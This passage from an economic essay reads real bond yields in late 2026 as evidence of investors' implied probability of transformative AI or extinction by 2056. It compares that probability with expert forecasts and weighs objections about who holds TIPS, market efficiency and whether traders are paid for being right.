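To tell a probability of 5% to 20% from zero, we would therefore need to know the no-AI yield to within 0.1 to 0.3 points. We would also have to assume that a boom would be explosive and widely shared, which keeps m low, and that AI isn't pushing yields down in other ways. A 5% chance that AI leaves bondholders half as rich would cancel the effect of a 5.6% chance of transformative AI. If AI also makes government debt safer, and this lowers yields by 0.2 to 0.4 points, as in Wachter and Wachter's model, that would cancel the effect of a 6% to 13% chance.

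### What the yields of late 2026 exclude

If m is about 0.1 and the no-AI yield is between 1.1% and 3.3%, investors see a 2% to 55% chance of explosive growth or extinction by the end of 2056. For the end of 2036, with m at 0.28, the range is 0% to 23%.

Under the standard assumptions, the yields therefore rule out a high probability, since a chance above about 75% within thirty years would require a no-AI yield as low as the pandemic's. They are consistent with a middling or low probability, including zero. An investor who gives a 10% chance and one who gives a 40% chance could both consider a yield of 3.36% fair, but their estimates of the yield without AI would differ by 1.2 points.

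We can rule out high probabilities only if m is low. If AI brings only a mild boom, or if its gains go to people who don't set bond prices, m could be 0.5 or more. A thirty-year probability of 90% would then require a no-AI yield of only about 1.4%, which is within the ordinary range. In that case we could infer very little from yields about the chance of such a world, though they would still limit the probability we could give to a fatal one, where m is 0.

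### The yields that published forecasts require

We can also run the model forwards to find the no-AI yield that would reconcile a published forecast with the market. The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) in April and May 2026. Its June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives their forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens in this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

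Older forecasts come from the judges of a 2023 essay contest run by the charity Open Philanthropy. They put the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043 at about 10% to 45%, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Metaculus forecasters put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95%.

The table assumes that each milestone marks the start of explosive growth in 85% of cases and extinction in the other 15%. It also assumes a constant arrival rate from December 2026, set to match the forecast.

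| Forecast | Chance by end of 2056 | Added to ten-year yield | Added to thirty-year yield | No-AI thirty-year yield that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest judges, lowest (10% by 2043) | 18% | 0.5 points | 0.6 points | 2.8% |
| Median expert (2050) | 59% | 2.1 points | 2.6 points | 0.7% |
| Median superforecaster (2047) | 64% | 2.4 points | 3.0 points | 0.4% |
| Contest judges, highest (45% by 2043) | 67% | 2.6 points | 3.3 points | 0.1% |
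| Metaculus (95% before 2040) | over 99% | 13 points | 17 points | −14% |

The bottom row is impossible. Metaculus forecasters may be right about human-level AI, but investors don't expect explosive growth or extinction to follow as soon as it arrives.

The dates from the institute's two groups are harder to dismiss. They match the market only if the no-AI yield is 0.4% to 0.7%. That is below the range that current models support, but the thirty-year real yield averaged about 0.5% in late 2019. Someone who thinks yields would have returned to that level under ordinary conditions could believe that investors already agree with the experts. At the end of 2022, by contrast, reconciling Cotra's dates with the market required a no-AI yield of about −1.3%.

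The table probably overstates the effect on yields that the institute's forecasts imply. The dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, and allowing for the chance that it doesn't would shrink the effect. AI could also match professionals at office work years before it changes the rest of the economy. If growth and any extinction come five years after the milestone, the experts' dates add 2.1 points to the thirty-year yield and 0.8 to the ten-year yield, which leaves no-AI yields of 1.2% and 2.1%.

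The 1.2% looks ordinary on its own, but the thirty-year no-AI yield would be almost a full point below the ten-year one, and long yields usually exceed short ones because of the term premium. Investors who gave AI no chance would have to expect short-term real rates to fall a long way after 2036. That's possible if the Fed's current policy is unusually tight, but it is an additional assumption.

### What low yields could show in 2023

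In their 2023 post, Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of less than ten years. The ten-year and thirty-year yields were both 1.6%. A 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years, at a constant arrival rate, adds 4.7 points to the ten-year yield, so the no-AI yield would have been about −3.1%. That is far below anything investors had accepted, even in the pandemic. The claim was sound if it meant that investors put the chance of transformative AI within ten years below 50%.

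The ten-year yield is weaker evidence against arrival near the end of the decade. If the whole 50% chance fell in the tenth year, it would add only 1.8 points to the ten-year yield, so the yield without AI would have to be −0.2%. It would add 2.3 points to the thirty-year yield, which would have to be −0.7% without AI. Any chance of arrival after year ten would lower that last figure further.

The late-2026 yields were consistent with investors giving transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, so they did not show that investors gave it almost no chance. A 10% chance adds about 0.75 points to the ten-year yield, which would have been 0.8% without it. A real yield of 0.8% would not have been unusual, since the yield had often been lower during the decade.

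In a rougher check in the post, Chow and colleagues fitted a straight line between real rates and later growth, and found that a 1.6% ten-year yield predicted US growth of 2.6% a year. They warned against taking the result too seriously, but added that growth so slow was clearly not compatible with transformative AI arriving in that period. An average of 2.6% across possible futures does rule out certain arrival, but it fits about a 5% chance if growth is otherwise 1.8% and explosive growth is equally likely to start in any of the ten years.

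The test still works on today's higher yields. A 50% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2036 would require a no-AI ten-year real yield of about −1.8%, lower than the real yields of early 2022.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders drew a much stronger conclusion. They put the chance of the AI that the contest asked about, which they call transformative AGI, at 0.4% by 2043. Most of their argument has nothing to do with bonds. They multiply the chances of ten steps, each conditional on the steps before it:

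- 60% that researchers invent the algorithms
- 40% that AI learns faster than humans do
- 16% that running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person
- 60% that companies build cheap, capable robots at scale
- 46% that the production of chips and power grows enough
- 70% that regulation doesn't derail progress, and 90% that caution prompted by AI itself doesn't
- 70%, 90% and 95% that wars, pandemics and depressions don't

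They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds" but argue that their steps are all necessary and properly conditional. Still, a pessimistic bias shared by all ten estimates would greatly lower the result. Moving each one halfway to 100% raises the product from 0.4% to 12%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also cite low interest rates in support, but the support is slight. In 2023, a twenty-year bond would have covered the period to 2043. A 0.4% chance of transformative AI by then adds about 0.02 percentage points to its yield, and a 10% chance adds 0.44. The best estimate of the no-AI yield has a standard error of 0.55 points, so even an observed yield that matched it exactly would have raised the odds favoring 0.4% over 10% by a factor of only about 1.35.

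Low rates were strong evidence against the top of the judges' range, because a 45% chance would have added 2.4 percentage points to yields. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders disagreed with the judges only about how unlikely AGI by 2043 was. To show from yields that the chance was below 1%, they would have needed to know the no-AI yield to within a few hundredths of a point.

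## Decide whose probability the result is

Even if we knew the no-AI yield exactly, the result would be only the probability that the model's investor assigns to transformative AI. That investor is an average household that trades bonds freely and considers thirty years of possible AI progress when it decides how much to save. It would have to believe there was a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2056 to produce the yield in the worked example. Real investors disagree with one another, and some never think about AI.

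Chow and colleagues describe asset prices as, crudely, a wealth-weighted average across investors. If the EIS is 1, m is the same for everyone, and investors can trade freely on their beliefs, the implied probability is exactly the average of investors' probabilities, weighted by wealth. A result of 25% could mean that everyone sees a 25% chance of transformative AI, or that people with a quarter of the wealth are certain of it and the rest have ruled it out.

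### Who holds long TIPS

Long TIPS are an imperfect gauge of what investors believe about AI, because many owners buy them for unrelated reasons. *TIPS Issuance, Demand, and Level of Supply* (2023), a presentation by the U.S. Treasury's advisory committee, describes the program as serving investors who need inflation protection. The clearest case is a pension fund that owes inflation-linked pensions in 2056. The fund will still owe them if AI makes everyone rich, and nobody will claim them if humanity dies out. A matching TIPS covers the pensions whenever they have to be paid, so the fund has a reason to hold it whatever it thinks of AI. Insurers also match long-term promises with bonds, but they have less use for TIPS because most of their promises are fixed sums of money.

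The buyers at auctions are a fairly small group. According to Newsquawk's *Auction History*, indirect bidders bought an average of about 76% of the thirty-year TIPS in the six auctions before August 2026. These bidders are the usual proxy for foreign buyers and for "real money" institutions, such as pension funds, that invest without borrowing. Schrager's *Inflation and TIPS* reports that foreign investors owned 43% of all TIPS around 2021, when they were adding to their holdings because inflation was high. The Kansas City Fed notes that foreigners and the Federal Reserve held over 70% of the debt in the wider Treasury market before the 2008 financial crisis, though the foreign share has since fallen. The Fed buys bonds to steer the economy, and many foreign buyers are central banks that want dollar reserves.

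A fund manager who did worry about AI would have little reason to act on it. In the comments under Chow and colleagues' 2023 post, *AGI and the EMH*, one reader thought it would be borderline illegal for a pension fund to stop covering payments after 2045 on the grounds that the world would probably have ended. Another pointed out that the manager wouldn't personally gain from selling the fund's bonds.

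Such holders distort the calculation only if their demand changes, because the no-AI yield already reflects steady demand. BlackRock's *Fixed Income* says that pension funds with more assets than they need, after years of strong share returns, have good reason to lock in today's high real yields. If their buying has lowered the thirty-year yield, we will underestimate the probability.

### Why the price might still be informative

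Prices can reflect views that most holders don't have, as long as somebody is willing to trade on them. Chow and colleagues rely on the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that an asset's price already incorporates all public information about it, so nobody should expect to beat the market systematically. They think the price is almost certainly wrong, but that nobody knows whether it is too high or too low.

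Their main reason is the money at stake. Privately held Treasuries were worth about $17 trillion, and a one-point rise in yields would have cut their value by about 4%. A three-point rise, roughly what Cotra's dates imply, would have cut it by 12%, or $2.04 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years left would have accounted for a little over half of that loss, so Chow and colleagues counted only those and rounded down to $1 trillion. If AI were that close, they argue, sharp investors would be selling long bonds until the profit was gone.

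With the no-AI yield of 2.5% from the worked example, the median expert's date of 2050 implies a thirty-year yield of about 5.1%, compared with the actual 3.36%. The same arithmetic on the same stock of bonds now gives a smaller potential gain of about $650 billion.

They also cite cases in which investors seemed to know more than the public. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, share prices appear to have pointed to the responsible contractor before any definitive information came out. The economist Armen Alchian noticed in the 1950s that shares in lithium producers had jumped 461% after hydrogen bomb tests, while shares in producers of other radioactive metals had barely moved. He wrote a paper inferring that the bombs used lithium, and his employer, the RAND research institute, suppressed the paper.

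Those cases involve single companies or metals over days or months. The closest evidence for long horizons is their own finding that higher real yields were followed by faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, a reply on the same forum, objects that growth and interest rates both drifted down over those decades, so the many observations may reflect only two trends.

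Readers of the post argued about whether markets reacted too slowly to Covid. Some had bought options that paid off when shares crashed in February 2020, and they took the delay as proof that investors can overlook an obvious danger. One reader replied that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases, so the crash came just as the evidence did. Neither timeline is much help in judging the bond market. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects misaligned AI to kill everyone, pointed out that even a trader who foresaw the pandemic would have struggled to predict what real interest rates did next.

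Economists call a related difficulty the joint hypothesis problem. We can test whether a price is right only by comparing it with a model of the right price, so a mismatch could mean that either the price or the model is wrong. If yields look too low for Cotra's dates, her dates may be too early, investors may be mistaken, or the formula may be wrong. The fall in yields around AI releases makes an error in the formula more plausible than it seemed in 2023.

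### Whether a correct bet would pay

Yudkowsky's main objection was that traders have no reason to correct this price. Traders normally move a price early because they expect to profit when others come to agree with them, but they can't collect if AI kills everyone. He said of a professional trader, "If you're right, you're dead and not paid." A trader who is wrong looks foolish and may be fired. On this view, bond prices can reflect only what investors will believe in the next few years, while they are still alive to trade.

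Jakob extends the argument to good outcomes with a thought experiment about a machine that pays out $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. The payout is worthless to its last owner, who will be either dead or too rich to care. Nobody should therefore buy the machine the day before AI arrives, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, including today. An investor who expects AI soon would do better to spend a little more now. One investor's spending wouldn't move interest rates, because the world's assets are worth at least $500 trillion. Jakob thinks tens of millions of people would have to save less to move them, which makes yields something like a survey of the American and European upper middle class.

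Chow and colleagues reply that every trader who thinks they have an edge is betting that others will eventually notice the same thing, so the objection would rule out betting against any mispriced asset. They concede that the objection has force for someone who doubts that markets are efficient and also expects AI to go from harmless to fatal almost overnight. Otherwise, the trader can profit before AI arrives.

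Suppose an investor borrows $100 worth of the thirty-year bond in December 2026, sells it, earns 2.7% on the cash, and buys the bond back five years later. If other investors have come to expect transformative AI by then and the yield is three percentage points higher, the profit is about $59. If nothing has changed, the loss is about $4. If the yield has fallen by a percentage point for some ordinary reason, the loss is about $37. The bet can succeed without everyone being convinced of doom, but yields have to rise within a few years, and the investor has to withstand any losses before they do.

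So the objection is strongest for a sudden catastrophe. One reply to Yudkowsky argued that faster growth and increasing danger would probably come first, in which case yields would rise and traders would be paid. But if half of the scenarios that investors fear would arrive without warning, and traders ignore those, an implied probability of 25% would correspond to a belief of about 50%.

Caleb Maresca, the economist who modelled a race to own capital, disputed the other half of the argument in the comments on Jakob's post. He suggested that people may still want money after a boom, for status, political influence or perhaps to own a galaxy. If so, they would bet just before everyone else cut their saving, others would bet before them, and yields would rise early. Jakob answered that this can't support the 2023 argument, which depends on money losing most of its value.

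In Maresca's 2025 model, winning a bet before AI arrives is very valuable because it lets a household own more capital when it does, yet yields still rise. Under this model, the inversion formula, with m near 0.1, would no longer be the right one.

### Whether believers have enough money

An interest rate trader at a large hedge fund commented on the 2023 post that nobody in those markets was talking about AI causing a surge in growth. The trader said that rates traders rarely price in anything more than a year or two away, even events with known dates, and that if expectations of a distant boom did push yields up, the Federal Reserve would cut rates and buy bonds to protect the economy. The argument about the Federal Reserve seems weaker over thirty years than over five, because holding rates far below the level that balances saving and investment would eventually cause inflation.

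Chow and colleagues replied that the idea was no secret. The asset manager Cathie Wood expected human-level AI within six to twelve years and wrote that it could speed up growth to 30–50% a year. Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the premise that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. Halperin later gave another example to the Mercatus Center. In February 2026 a widely read essay by Citrini imagined AI wiping out white-collar incomes by 2028, and share prices fell at about the same time. Halperin took this as a sign of how far ahead investors look, though the link between the essay and the fall is a guess.

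Investors can expect transformative AI without having enough money to move a price. Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the discussion of Jakob's post, said he knew many investors who expected it soon, but that they bought AI shares because the returns were better. He thought a few investors with tens or hundreds of billions of dollars couldn't set the price of chip companies, let alone of government bonds. If total wealth is $500 trillion, the figure Jakob uses, people with $500 billion who were certain of transformative AI would add only 0.1 percentage points to the wealth-weighted average probability.

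Believers in transformative AI can have more influence if they borrow, or if success makes them richer and attracts imitators. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the 2008 crisis, which some traders foresaw and made huge profits from without moving the wider market in time. Since 2023, though, some very large companies that believe in transformative AI have begun borrowing in the bond market. A technology company that issues long-term bonds to build data centres is on the same side of the market as a trader who shorts bonds.

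I find the shortage of capital more convincing than the missing payoff, because it doesn't depend on how AI arrives. It would keep yields from tracking the truth about AI, but they would still reflect what the investors with most of the money believe. A contributor to the forum discussion *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* similarly concedes that, although the objection about new goods stops us from reading investors' beliefs literally off yields, a low rate is still evidence that most investors don't expect such AI soon.

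### Whether people facing extinction would save less

The half of the calculation that covers extinction assumes that people who expect to die will spend more now. Suppose a household has $2 million to spend over forty years, with no interest, no impatience and an EIS of 1. It would normally spend $50,000 a year. If it learns of a 50% chance that everyone will die in ten years, it should spend $80,000 a year until then and $40,000 a year if it survives. The household would save far less, but it would benefit only as much as it would from spending 5.6% more each year for life. Many people might not bother, or might plan for the futures in which they live, since their savings matter only in those.

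Chow and colleagues answer with evidence on individual risk of death, including the study of AIDS therapy in Malawi. In a separate experiment there, Ciancio and co-authors told people who were too pessimistic about their life expectancy how long they were likely to live, and those people then invested more in farming and livestock. In US survey data, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle found that people who were pessimistic about their survival saved less, after controlling for income, attitudes to risk and cognitive ability.

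The experiment is the best evidence of these, since it changed only what people believed. The lower college completion among people who know they carry the Huntington's gene is weaker evidence. They have fewer working years to earn back the cost of a degree, so they may drop out without spending any more on themselves.

There is much less evidence at the level of a whole society. Maternal deaths in Sri Lanka fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, and Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney found that each extra year of life expectancy raised schooling by 3%. The Cold War studies are inconclusive because the later paper reports that, in American data, people who feared nuclear war saved more, which is the opposite of what the 2023 post reported.

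Chow and colleagues don't claim that any of this shows interest rates rising with the risk of extinction. They note that ordinary savers needn't look ahead if financial markets do, as in a model by Dupraz, Le Bihan and Matheron. In that case, the question is again whether traders would profit from acting on their forecasts and how much money they have.

### How to use the figure

A fair statement of the result is that on 2 December 2026, investors priced thirty-year TIPS as if they saw a 2% to 55% chance of explosive growth or extinction by the end of 2056, assuming an extra dollar would be worth about a tenth as much in either case as it would otherwise.

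This probability is comparable with another forecast only if both are about the same event. The median expert's date of 2050 for AI that outperforms professionals gives a 59% chance of such AI by 2056. If that expert thinks such AI has only an even chance of bringing explosive growth or extinction by then, the chance of explosive growth or extinction by 2056 is about 30%, well inside the range from yields. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree about the economy mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, not because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. Yields respond to those effects, so they provide evidence about what forecasters disagree on most.

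Chow and colleagues called their argument the best "outside view" evidence on when transformative AI will arrive, meaning evidence that doesn't depend on detailed knowledge of the technology. They also called it one model among several to consider. The table shows weighted averages of the implied probability and the estimate of someone who puts the chance of explosive growth or extinction by 2056 at 60%. The weights are illustrative.

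| View of bond prices | Weight on yields | Average if yields imply 2% | Average if 25% | Average if 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, with traders rewarded in time | one half | 31% | 43% | 58% |
| Informative only about AI that gives warning | one quarter | 46% | 51% | 59% |
| Mostly the views of people who ignore AI | one tenth | 54% | 57% | 60% |

Someone who gives bond prices half the weight still ends up with a probability anywhere from 31% to 58%, depending on the yield they assume bonds would have without AI. If bond prices imply a probability of 25%, moving from the most sceptical view of those prices to the most trusting lowers the average by only 14 percentage points.

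Averaging is also a mistake if the other forecast already relies on interest rates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited a one-year real rate of 1.2% in May 2023 as "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next twenty years, but a one-year rate has almost no bearing on 2043. A forecaster who has used a one-year rate this way should remove it from the forecast before adding the long-term yield.
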